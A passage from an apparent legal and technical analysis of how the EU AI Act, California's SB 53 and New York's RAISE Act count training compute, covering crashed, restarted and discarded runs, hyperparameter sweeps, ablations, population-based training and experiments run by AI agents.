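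The definition in SB 1047 didn't settle which runs to count either, since it referred only to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Counting more runs could have affected the size of fines as well as the scope of the law. Penalties would have reached 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a broader count would have raised the maximum.

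New York's legislature was more precise the following year. Its RAISE Act, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "compute cost" as the cost of compute "used in the final training run of a model". This wording plainly excludes experiments. Two groups of models were covered:

- models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million
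- models distilled from one of those, at a compute cost above $5 million

The word "final" applied only to the cost test, so one could argue that the legislature meant to count operations more widely. The difference would rarely have mattered, because a model in the first group had to meet both tests. If its final run cost $60 million, it was outside the law however much its developer had spent on experiments. The same limit applied at company level, since only a "large developer" had duties, meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in compute costs on training frontier models.

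The two tests would have given similar results at recent chip speeds. With the Commission's example figures for an H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 5.6 × 10^7

At that speed, a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs $100 million if an hour on the chip costs about $1.80. As chips became cheaper to use, some models above the operations threshold would have fallen below the cost threshold, and the law would no longer have covered them.

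New York later dropped the cost test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislative leaders to change it, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). In a memorandum, she objected that the original version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

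The amendment, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the old article and replaced it with one built on California's definitions. The compute clause is the same as California's, including the phrase "original training run". New York added its own limits, covering only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state and exempting academic research at accredited universities there. Like California, New York now places the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

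The governor had asked for more specificity, yet the amendment removed the only phrase in the law that specified which run to count. The simpler explanation is that the phrase was removed along with the cost test it belonged to, though supporters of a broad count could treat its removal as deliberate. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that California's text replaced much of the original. Nothing in that history suggests that legislators debated experiments and decided to include them.

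The amendment also dropped the separate rule for distilled models. Under the 2025 text, at the chip price in the example above, a distilled model could have been covered with a final run of about 5 × 10^24 operations. Now it is covered only above 10^26 operations, like any other model.

### Who could settle the question

A California court will probably face the question only if a company is close to the compute threshold. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. An employee could also bring the question to court by suing under SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which protect employees of frontier developers. Suppose a company used 8 × 10^25 operations on its final run and 4 × 10^25 on experiments, then punished a safety researcher for reporting a danger. Unless the company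 had planned a larger run, its status as a frontier developer would depend on whether the experiments counted.

California's legislature could settle the matter by rewriting the definition. The state's Department of Technology must send it recommendations by January 1, 2027, and every year after. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, and the department can only advise. It must consider similar thresholds in international standards and follow any federal definition that is consistent with the Act's purposes. The statute favours simple definitions that developers can apply before training. This supports counting only the planned run, because a developer can't know in advance how many experiments it will need.

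The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 is the best official explanation so far of the California law's scope, but its discussion of scope doesn't mention experiments or failed runs. The analysis is also somewhat unreliable on technical details. In describing SB 1047, the committee wrongly expanded FLOP as "floating-point operations per second".

New York can issue a rule on what counts as training compute without new legislation. The amended law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer it, and the office can adopt rules "as needed". New York courts would probably give such a rule some weight. In *Red Hook*, the court accepted that judges should uphold an agency's application of a broad statutory term if it has a rational basis. A rule that added every experiment to the total would be harder to defend than one that explained how to treat several runs leading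 to the same weights.

The office can also collect information before it takes a position. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, and the office decides what information the form requires beyond a few basics. It could ask for a compute total and the method behind it, or for separate figures on experiments. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, so a dispute over the count could come up at that hearing before it reaches a court. From 2028 the office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law.

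## Do failed, restarted and discarded runs count?

A developer who plans one long training run usually also repeats parts of it, makes false starts and runs side branches. Whether this extra work counts depends largely on how much of it the developer keeps, which depends on how engineers save and recover a run.

### How large runs fail and recover

Large runs usually synchronize thousands of chips, so every chip must finish a step before any can begin the next. One broken chip can therefore stop the whole job, and bigger clusters stop more often. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on the 480 chips used to train K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters (unrelated to Kimi K2). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days on the roughly 16,000 chips Meta used for Llama 3. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance and updates.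 The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

Checkpoints limit how much work a run loses in a crash. To restart a run, a checkpoint must hold the weights, the optimizer's running statistics, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the run's place in the data. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, reports that a checkpoint for a 20-billion-parameter model takes up 232 gigabytes and that each save pauses training for about 24 seconds. After a crash, the software loads the latest checkpoint and the chips repeat every step since then.

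Saving more often means repeating less, but every save costs time. If a save takes *s* seconds, the interval between saves is *T* and a failure comes every *M* seconds on average, the share of time lost is roughly

s/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the pause for saving. The second is the repeated work, because a crash comes on average halfway between two saves. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives T = √(2sM). With a 24-second save and a failure every three hours,

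T = √(2 × 24 × 10,800) = 720 seconds

The developer should save every 12 minutes, and will then spend about 3.3% of the time on steps that it has to do twice.

Meta's later experience fits that estimate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a job on about 32,000 chips lost 3–5% of its chip time to this kind of recovery. At 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a full restart to take up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. To reduce this loss, they divide the cluster into groups that each train a full copy of the model on a different share of the data. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training, which raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

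In silent data corruption, a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error, which makes the fault harder to notice than a crash. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, jumped by more than 10 million. If engineers discover such a fault hours later, they may have to roll the run back to a point before it and repeat everything after that. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a quicker method, in which the system immediately repeats any step with suspicious readings and compares the results. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps this way, and only 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault. About 4.5% of all the steps that Google's chips computed during the run were replays or rollbacks.

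Training can also go wrong when the chips are healthy. Marin, a lab that publishes its work as it goes, kept a detailed log of training a 32-billion-parameter model whose loss repeatedly jumped. The team first tried to limit the size of each update. It tightened one limit at about step 56,000, added another at about step 72,000, and set the software to skip updates that looked abnormal. The jumps became milder but didn't stop, and by step 80,000 the team could no longer control them.

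Marin then tried two fixes from the step-80,000 checkpoint. The first rebuilt the optimizer's statistics, which kept the run stable for a few thousand steps before it became unstable again. The second used a different optimizer and also failed. Finally, the team changed the architecture by adding a normalisation step called QK-Norm to the attention mechanism, but it started from the old weights. "We aren't going to start from scratch," Marin wrote at the time. The loss rose at the switch, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and didn't spike again.

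Marin also redid its "cooldown", a closing phase in which the learning rate falls towards zero and the data mixture improves. The first attempt, named Bison, started from step 160,000, used 1.074 trillion tokens and ran to its planned end. The team then found that the training data contained questions from a mathematics benchmark and that its method of shuffling the data was poor. It went back to step 160,000 and ran a second cooldown of the same length, named Mantis, with both problems fixed.

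Marin reports training the finished model on a total of 6.437 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. This total excludes Bison and the failed rescues. Bison would add about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 17%. Marin estimates that the rescues used roughly 0.02 trillion tokens. That looks low, since 2,000 steps at its batch size would take about 0.07 trillion, but either amount is at most about 1% of the total.

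### The SmolLM3 restart

Marin built on its old weights, but Hugging Face chose to discard SmolLM3's, because the fault dated from before the first step.

The main run had already had one false start, when processing speed collapsed within hours of the first launch. The shared storage couldn't hold the 24-terabyte dataset, so the team copied the data to each machine's own drives. The speed still dropped at intervals, and the team traced this to the program feeding data to the chips. That program was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run. The team switched to an older program, which read long documents straight through, and shuffled the data in advance to compensate.

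The second launch went smoothly for two days, with loss falling and benchmark scores rising. But Hugging Face was also comparing the model with saved checkpoints of its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor, SmolLM2. After about 1 trillion tokens, the new 3-billion-parameter model was doing worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point, despite better data.

The team had tested every change to the architecture and data, so it suspected the training software. The clearest difference was that SmolLM3 needed tensor parallelism, which split each layer's weights between two chips, while SmolLM2 had fitted on one. The team hadn't tested this separately because its 3-billion-parameter ablations had also used tensor parallelism and their results had seemed reasonable. It then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's exact set-up, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The loss was consistently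 higher with tensor parallelism.

The cause was a mistake in the random seeds, the numbers that determine which random values a program produces. Training begins from random weights, and both chips had received the same seed, so the two halves of each split layer started out correlated instead of independent. The model could still learn, but less efficiently. Hugging Face gave each chip its own seed, repeated the comparison and found that the two versions now matched. The team fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap.

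It could have carried on from the existing checkpoint. Hugging Face decided against this because half the weights had started badly, and it expected to end up with a model about as good as SmolLM2 that had cost almost twice as much to train. By the formula, the lost run came to

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

or about 9% of the 2 × 10^23 FLOP in the completed one. The team reports no other change before the new start, so it apparently kept the architecture, the data mixture, the training settings and the repaired data pipeline. It kept none of the weights.

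### Applying the rules to seven cases

The table gives the most likely answer for each case, and the brackets show how firm that answer is. "In" means that the compute counts toward the released model's total, except in the fifth row, where it means that the compute carries over to the developer's next model.

| Case | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Steps lost in a crash and repeated | Out (moderate) | In (moderate) |
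| Steps undone by a rollback | Out (moderate) | In (weak) |
| Restart from zero | Out (firm) | Out (moderate) |
| Restart that reuses old weights | In (firm) | In (firm) |
| Run abandoned after passing the threshold | Out (firm) | Out (moderate) |
| Branches merged or averaged into the final weights | In (firm) | In (moderate) |
| Several full runs, only the best released | Out (weak) | Out (moderate) |

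**Crashes and rollbacks.** The European Commission's rules are better read as leaving out steps lost in a crash. The Commission wants providers to include any compute that directly contributes to "parameter updates in the model", which literally covers a lost step, because the step did update the parameters. But the general rule is about whether compute contributes to the model's capabilities, and the lost step contributed nothing to those of the released model, because the crash erased the update and the chips had to redo it. The Commission also lets providers leave out the recomputation of activations, which likewise repeats earlier arithmetic. There is a further reason to leave out Google's immediate repeats of suspicious steps, since their purpose is diagnostic.

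The American wording, by contrast, suggests that steps repeated after a crash count. California and New York count "computing for the original training run". People would ordinarily call a run that crashes and resumes from a checkpoint one run, so the repeated steps are part of the computing for it. This could make the American total a few percent higher than the European one for the same model.

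Rollbacks are similar, except that people may learn something from them. Engineers who go back 4,000 steps and skip a batch of bad text have learnt which text to avoid, so the EU exclusion for human lessons applies. In the US, a short rollback is still part of the run, but a long one is harder to classify. Marin's Bison attempt, for example, lasted 32,000 steps and produced a complete model, which one could count separately, with its own compute total.

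SmolLM3's team restarted training from zero, so nothing from the lost run entered the released weights. The team carried over only a lesson learnt by humans, that the lost run's seeds were wrong. The lost run doesn't count under the EU idea of a lifecycle either, because the new run didn't build on anything the old one produced. The best argument for counting it is the word "intended" in recital 111 of the AI Act, since Hugging Face intended the first attempt to produce a capable model, but the Commission's rule is narrower.

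In the US, the "original" run is the one that later modifications start from. For SmolLM3, that is the completed run. This answer is less firm than the European one because a regulator could argue that both attempts belonged to one project with one design.

**A restart that reuses weights.** When Marin changed its model's architecture, it carried over the old weights. The Commission expressly includes the compute used to produce existing weights that a provider uses for "weight initialisation", so all 2.679 trillion tokens of the first phase count, and Marin includes them in its own total. The first phase also counts under the American statutes, whether the second phase is treated as a continuation of the original run or as a material modification of an earlier model.

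The EU rule doesn't adjust for how much of the old training survives. All the compute Marin used before the switch counts, even though its attention layers had to be partly retrained afterward. Suppose a developer abandons a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, copies only its table of token representations into a new model, and trains that model with another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The table is a small part of the model, but the whole earlier run trained it. On a literal reading, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. A provider could reasonably argue for counting a smaller share of the earlier run, but the Commission hasn't said how to calculate that share.

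Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and abandons it at 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. If it starts its next model from new random weights, the abandoned compute doesn't count toward that model. The abandoned model may still create duties. Since the company expected to pass the threshold, it should have notified the Commission before the run began. The duties fall on providers, meaning companies that place a model on the market, so the duties presumably lapse if the company drops the model and never uses it. The Commission's instructions on notification include a procedure for contesting a classification but none for a cancelled run.

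In California and New York, a company that abandons a model after using more than 10^26 operations on it is still a frontier developer. It has initiated the training of a frontier model and used the required compute, so its status no longer depends on what it "intends to use", as it would if the company had stopped below the threshold.

**Merged branches.** Developers can merge several related models by averaging their weights, and the result is sometimes better than any of them. The Commission counts the compute behind all the combined weights. The American statutes don't mention merging, but a merged model "was trained using" the compute behind each of its parts in a fairly direct sense.

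The branches usually share most of their history, and the developer should count the shared part once, since the chips performed those operations only once. For Llama 3, Meta averaged checkpoints from the end of a single pre-training run. This adds nothing to the count, because the later checkpoints' compute already includes that of the earlier ones. But in post-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta averaged models from experiments with different data and settings. If Meta had picked only the best model, the other experiments would have been discarded branches. Averaging put their weights into the product, so under today's EU rule their compute would count.

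SmolLM3 is itself a merge. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that late training had weakened the model's ability to handle long documents. To restore it, the team averaged several checkpoints from the last stage of post-training, then merged that average, weighted at 90%, with an older checkpoint that still handled long documents well, weighted at 10%. The 10% weight doesn't mean that only 10% of the older checkpoint's training compute counts. Here, that checkpoint appears to be an earlier stage of the final model's own training, so its compute is already in the total.

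Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then continues it in five different ways at 5 × 10^23 each. If it averages the five results, the EU total is

8 × 10^24 + 5 × (5 × 10^23) = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

and the model is over the threshold. If it releases the best branch and deletes the rest, and the losers stay out, the total is 8.5 × 10^24. The developer has used the same amount of compute either way.

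### Choosing the best of several runs

The difference between averaging and choosing matters most when a developer repeats the entire run. Suppose a company trains five models from start to finish, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, that differ only in their random seeds. It tests all five, releases the highest-scoring one and deletes the others.

One method is to count only the runs whose parameter updates are in the released model. All of those updates took place in the winning run, and the model file would be the same if the other four runs had never happened. The total is therefore 4 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues start from this method.

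Another test is to ask what the company had to do to get the model it chose. A single run would have given it a typical model. It couldn't have known in advance which seed would produce the best model, so it had to train all five to find out. On this test all the runs count, and the total of 2 × 10^25 is twice the EU threshold.

The Commission has already used the second kind of reasoning for synthetic data. It counts rejected samples as well, because the provider had to generate all the samples to find the best ones. Rejected samples are arguably like losing runs, since the winners would have been identical without them and the developer needed them only to choose. It isn't obvious why the compute used for rejected samples should count if the compute used for rejected models doesn't.

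The disagreement is about what "the model" means. The losing runs contributed nothing to its capabilities if it means one particular set of weights, but they raised its expected quality if it means whatever the company ends up releasing.

The exclusion for human lessons doesn't settle whether discarded runs count. Staff who look at five scores and pick the highest learn only which file to keep, not how to train a better model next time. If a program makes the choice, no human learns anything. Marin's two cooldowns are the closest documented example, and they fit the exclusion much better. Marin studied what had gone wrong in Bison, then corrected the data and the shuffling before running the phase again, rather than repeating the same recipe. The average benchmark score rose from 63.0 to 65.2, and the team could repeat the improvement from its notes.

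The purpose of the threshold favours leaving out the losing runs. Suppose the quality of identical runs follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of five runs will be about 1.16σ above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.54σ. Doubling the compute from five runs to ten therefore gains less than 0.4σ. If σ is small, a developer would do far better to use the same compute for one larger run. Counting every run, for a total of 2 × 10^25, would put the winner in the same class as a single model trained with all of that compute, which would probably be much more capable. Part of the winner's lead may also be luck in the test. Hugging Face found that repeating the same training with different seeds gave noticeably different scores on one long-document benchmark.

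That reasoning weakens if selection happens repeatedly within one run. A developer could train four copies for a week, keep the best, make four new copies of it and repeat this for ten weeks. Counting only the updates that led to the final model would include just a quarter of the compute. But each round starts from the previous winner, so the gains can add up, and selection becomes part of the training method. The Commission would then have good grounds to count the compute used to train the losing copies, particularly if a program manages the process.

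If a developer does five separate runs and keeps one, the Commission's text still favours counting only that one. Its general rule counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the Commission applied the necessity argument only to data. But a regulator could use the synthetic data example to argue that all five runs count, so a company whose result depends on this point should ask the AI Office before relying on the narrower reading. The American answer is somewhat firmer, because the statutes count the compute used to train "a foundation model", and each of the five is a foundation model with its own total.

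### Chip-hours pick up lost work

A developer may include or exclude failed work without considering the law, depending on how it counts compute. A count based on chip-hours includes failed work by default because the chips were running, while a count based on parameters and tokens leaves it out because developers normally take the number of tokens from the finished run.

SmolLM3's completed run took 24 days on 384 chips, for 11.2 trillion tokens. At that pace, the lost trillion tokens took a little over two days, or about 20,000 chip-hours. A total from the cluster's records, from the second launch to the end of pre-training, includes those hours unless someone removes them, but an estimate that multiplies 3 billion parameters by 11.2 trillion tokens leaves them out.

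The European Commission's formula for the second method is less clear than common practice about whether to count steps repeated after a crash. It multiplies the operations in one pass by the number of passes "made during training", and a repeated step is a pass that the chips made. In one of its examples, the Commission counts a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, because the model trained on it 164 times. A provider who followed the formula literally would include the repeated steps, although the rule on what contributes to capabilities suggests leaving them out.

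Chip-hours have the opposite problem, since they can include time when the chips did no training. Foreman describes a job that stopped producing output after step 37, with no error message. The machines stayed reserved for half an hour, adding chip-hours but no useful operations, until a watchdog program stopped the job.

The utilisation figure should correct for this, because the Commission defines it as an average over the whole period of use. But a provider can easily get this average wrong. If the chips in the 100,000-chip cluster that trains only 44% of the time reach 40% of their peak speed while training, the correct average is 17.6%. A provider that multiplies the total hours by 40% will report about 2.3 times the operations its chips performed, far outside the 30% margin. If it instead works out utilisation from the tokens in the finished run, its chip-hour estimate will count repeated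 steps only once and so leave out the lost work.

For a model close to the line, even ordinary repeats can change the result. With the share of replays and rollbacks that Google reported, a run with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP of lasting work would involve

9.6 × 10^24 ÷ (1 − 0.045) ≈ 1.005 × 10^25 FLOP

of computed steps. The first figure is below the EU threshold and the second is just above it.

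## Do hyperparameter sweeps, proxy models and ablations count?

EU guidance ordinarily lets a provider leave out compute used for sweeps and ablations, and the American statutes probably lead to the same result. Unlike work repeated after a crash, which belongs to the main run, a sweep or an ablation trains a separate model, usually a much smaller one, that the developer deliberately deletes. The answer is less certain when software or an AI agent, rather than a person, reads the results, or when weights from a trial end up in the product.

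### How small runs guide a large one

Hugging Face tested changes to SmolLM3 one at a time because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If a team wants to try four values for each of five settings, a full grid takes 4^5 = 1,024 runs, while a baseline plus three alternatives for each setting takes only 16. Testing one change at a time can miss changes that help only in combination. Hugging Face acknowledges that the parts of a model often interact in nonlinear ways, but it still advises against exhaustive grids.

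An ablation shows whether a change helps at the size of the test. It doesn't give the right setting for a model thousands of times larger, so some developers train a scaling-law series and fit a curve to it. Say the best learning rate is 0.0027 for runs of 10^17 FLOP, 0.0020 at 10^18 and 0.0015 at 10^19. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the best rate by about 0.75, which corresponds to

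η = k × C^(−0.125)

where η is the best learning rate, C the compute of the run and k a constant. Five more tenfold steps lead to a run of 10^24 FLOP and a rate of 0.0015 × 0.75^5 ≈ 0.00036.

If the team tried 40 combinations at each of the three budgets, the whole series took about 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.05% of the compute for the run it informs. But that run is 100,000 times larger than the largest experiment, so a careful team will want to check the prediction at a scale in between. A single check at 10^22 FLOP takes more than 20 times as much compute as the entire series.

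A technique called μTransfer makes the curve unnecessary for some settings. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, that is, as each layer gets more units. With the usual optimizers, one update moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, and a unit adds up the effects from all its inputs. If it has 32 times as many inputs, its output changes about 32 times as much per step, so a learning rate that suited the narrow network can make the wide one unstable. The developer therefore divides the learning rate of the inner layers by 32 and rescales the starting weights and the output to match. The best base setting then stays nearly the same at every width, so the developer can tune the narrow network and use the same setting for the wide one.

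The number of parameters in a model's inner layers grows with the square of the width, so a trial at one thirty-second of the width takes about a thousandth of the compute to train on the same text. Greg Yang and colleagues, who introduced μTransfer in 2022, tuned hyperparameters on a network with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7% as much compute as the large run.

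### What a sweep adds up to

A hundred of Hugging Face's standard tests, with 1 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens each, come to

100 × 6 × (1 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^9) ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP

or about 14% of SmolLM3's final run. Chip time gives nearly the same answer. A day and a half on eight chips is 288 chip-hours, so a hundred tests take 28,800, compared with about 221,000 for the completed run. At the same size per test, the full grid of 1,024 runs would have used more compute than the model itself, and the 16-run version only about 2% as much.

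A hundred tests of this size use about 0.3% of the compute of a run at the EU threshold and 0.03% of one at the American threshold. They could change a frontier model's status only if its compute was already just below a threshold. Tests at the full size of the model, like some of SmolLM3's, could change its status more easily. If a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses 1% of that for each test, 25 tests bring the total to the EU threshold of 10^25, and a 26th exceeds it.

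### When a person reads the results

After a sweep, an engineer usually looks at the loss curves, picks a learning rate and enters it in the configuration of the main run. The European Commission's exclusion for lessons learned by humans covers this, so the provider can leave the sweep out of its training compute. The provider can also leave out the compute used to fit a scaling law's coefficients or to find settings with μTransfer. It shouldn't matter that software fitted the curve, as long as a person used the result to decide how to train the model.

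Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a different test. They would exclude work that a developer could have "performed at any point without affecting training outcomes". A learning-rate sweep fits that description because its results would have been just as useful if the team had run it a year earlier.

In California and New York, the narrow reading excludes proxy models. The broad reading is most plausible for full-size ablations, because they share most of the released model's design and software. But even those tests adjust weights that the developer then deletes.

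### Search without a person

If software runs the whole sweep and starts the main run with the best settings it found, the exclusion for human lessons, read literally, doesn't apply. The Commission presents its exclusions as examples, so falling outside this one doesn't by itself mean the sweep counts. But a successful sweep does fall under the general rule for including compute.

Reading the log afterwards wouldn't let the provider exclude this compute. The exclusion is for compute that helps "only" through lessons people learn from it, and here the model received the setting before anyone had read about it.

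Under the literal reading, though, a developer could lower the legal total by the size of the sweep just by having an engineer look at the final table and press a button. For an ordinary sweep, it makes more sense to treat the chosen setting as a lesson even if a program chose it. A provider that takes this view should still record the sweep separately, so that it can add the compute if the AI Office disagrees.

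Population-based training fits the exclusion less well, because it copies weights as well as settings from one run to another. In this method, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, a program trains several copies of a model in parallel with different settings. It periodically scores the copies, replaces the weights of the weakest with those of the strongest, varies the settings slightly and continues training them all.

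Suppose ten copies train for 20 intervals and each uses 6 × 10^22 FLOP per interval. The population uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the EU threshold. But the winner's weights descend from only one copy in each interval, so the updates that produced them used 20 × 6 × 10^22 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the threshold.

Those updates certainly count. Under the EU rules the rest probably does too, because the repeated selection is part of the training method and isn't an experiment for people to learn from. The expert study is less clear. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to choose data according to the model's current performance, and choosing settings that way is similar. But they would exclude discarded branches, and most copies in a population are eventually discarded.

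The American legal phrase "original training run" may cover the whole population of model copies, because one program manages them as a single job and weights move between them.

A provider can also turn population-based training back into a sweep by recording the sequence of settings that the winning model went through and using it to train a new model from scratch. The new model then contains no weights from the population. In the example, retraining takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which increases the total compute used by a tenth. The provider could then argue that the population was only used to find a schedule, and report a total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

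### When an experiment's weights survive

Some developers train a small proxy model, copy its layers into a bigger network and continue training. Under the Commission's rule on weight initialisation, the compute used to train the proxy then counts toward the bigger model's total. Using one of Hugging Face's standard test models as the proxy would add 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is negligible, and the addition matters only when the starting model is large.

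If a team trains a hundred proxy models and enlarges the best one, it is unclear whether the other 99 count. The same uncertainty applies to the unreleased models when a developer trains several full models and releases one. Proxies used to choose a learning rate are easier to leave out than proxies trained as candidates for enlargement.

California and New York probably also count the enlarged proxy, because a small model trained on broad text can be the "preceding foundation model" that the developer modifies.

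A pilot run starts as a full-size test and can become the first part of the main run. SmolLM3's full-size tests each used 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP to train on 100 billion tokens. If the team had continued one of them as the main run, its compute would have counted from the first step under all three laws. Nobody can classify a pilot correctly until they know whether it was continued, so developers who might continue one need to record which checkpoint each run started from.

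Continuing a pilot also affects when duties begin. In the EU, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, so if a pilot grows into that run, the lifecycle would have begun while staff still thought they were running a test. The duty to notify depends on what the provider can reasonably foresee, so the two-week notification period seems to start with the decision to continue. In California, whether a company is a frontier developer depends partly on the compute it intends to use, so it probably becomes one when it decides to extend a pilot past 10^26 operations.

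### Experiments run by AI agents

An ordinary search program chooses between options that a person gave it, but an AI agent can decide what to test, write the code, run the experiment, interpret the result and plan the next one. As of late 2026, leading laboratories use agents for a growing share of this work. The AI company Anthropic said in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

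Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement in choosing what to do next, a decision in which researchers apply the lessons of earlier experiments. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It reviewed internal performance data, compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth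 in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But even a smaller speed-up would mean that AI systems now do research that people did when the Commission wrote its exclusion for lessons learnt "by humans".

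On a literal reading of those words, the count grows as agents take over more of the research. A company might use 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a final run and 8 × 10^24 for the successful experiments behind it. If people learn all the lessons from those experiments, the total is 6 × 10^24. If agents learn the lessons from 26% of the experimental compute, the total is about 8.1 × 10^24, and if their share passes half, it exceeds the 10^25 threshold. Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work, which may differ greatly from the share of compute, because agents could be running many tiny experiments while people plan the few large ones.

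The wording supports the literal reading. The Commission could have written "lessons learnt" without qualification, and the exclusion is an exception to a broad rule. There are also practical arguments for this reading. Human lessons are hard to trace to particular models, but agents can keep a complete record of which experiment led to which change. When people do the research, their time limits how many experiments they can learn from. With agents, a company can use compute both to run more experiments and to interpret them, so its experimental compute may be a better indicator of how capable the next model will be.

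The purposive reading starts from the threshold's purpose, which is to identify highly capable models. Two companies could arrive at the same recipe, one through its staff and the other through an AI agent, and train identical models. It would be odd to presume that only the second model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission also describes its example of exploratory research without specifying who does it. On this reading, the word "humans" reflects how laboratories worked in 2025, and the exclusion covers any knowledge that a person could have written down and used.

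The two readings agree in some cases and differ in others:

| What happens after the agent's experiment | Literal reading | Purposive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff study the results and choose the setting | Out | Out |
| Staff read the agent's summary and approve its choice | Probably out | Out |
| Staff approve the change without reading about the results | In | Out |
| The agent changes the recipe and starts the main run | In | Out |
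| The agent starts the main run from weights it trained in the experiment | In | In |

The second and third rows show how much the literal reading depends on whether the engineer understood the experiment or merely clicked to approve it. A regulator can hardly observe this, because a software log records the approval either way.

METR's finding about training compute gives only limited support to the literal reading. If models improve faster than growth in training compute can explain, the final run's compute becomes a poorer guide to capability. Counting the experiments too would help only if the extra capability came from using more compute on them. Agents may instead be choosing better experiments or writing better code with the same amount of compute, and that improvement wouldn't appear in any FLOP count.

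The purposive reading is less convincing when agents direct a research programme from beginning to end than when they carry out a narrow task set by staff, such as finding a learning rate. The Commission's wording and the better records both favour counting the compute from an agent-directed programme. A provider whose total depends on that compute would be unwise to leave it out without asking the AI Office.

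Agents also use compute to think. An agent with 100 billion active parameters that processes a billion tokens while planning and analysing experiments takes about

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

which is a little less than one of Hugging Face's standard tests. The literal reading would logically include this too, since the agent's analysis contributed to the result. If the developer later trains a model on the agent's private reports or transcripts, the forward passes that wrote them count on either reading, because the text has become synthetic data.

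The American statutes don't distinguish between what people learn and what machines learn, so if an ablation doesn't count when an engineer runs it, it doesn't count when an AI agent runs it either.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of technological developments, including the automation of AI research, at a meeting of the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026. The Commission could settle much of the question by deleting or explaining the words "by humans" in the Guidelines.

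### Research that serves many models

Much research isn't tied to one model, and published innovations give some idea of how much compute that research takes. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Where an innovation's original paper gave enough detail, he added up the compute for all the models trained in it, including ablations.

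The innovations often took very little compute to develop by today's standards. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the compute for one standard SmolLM3 test. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a transformer's attention step, took 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute, typically because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and so needed no full training run to show their value. A researcher limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could have developed about half of the 36.

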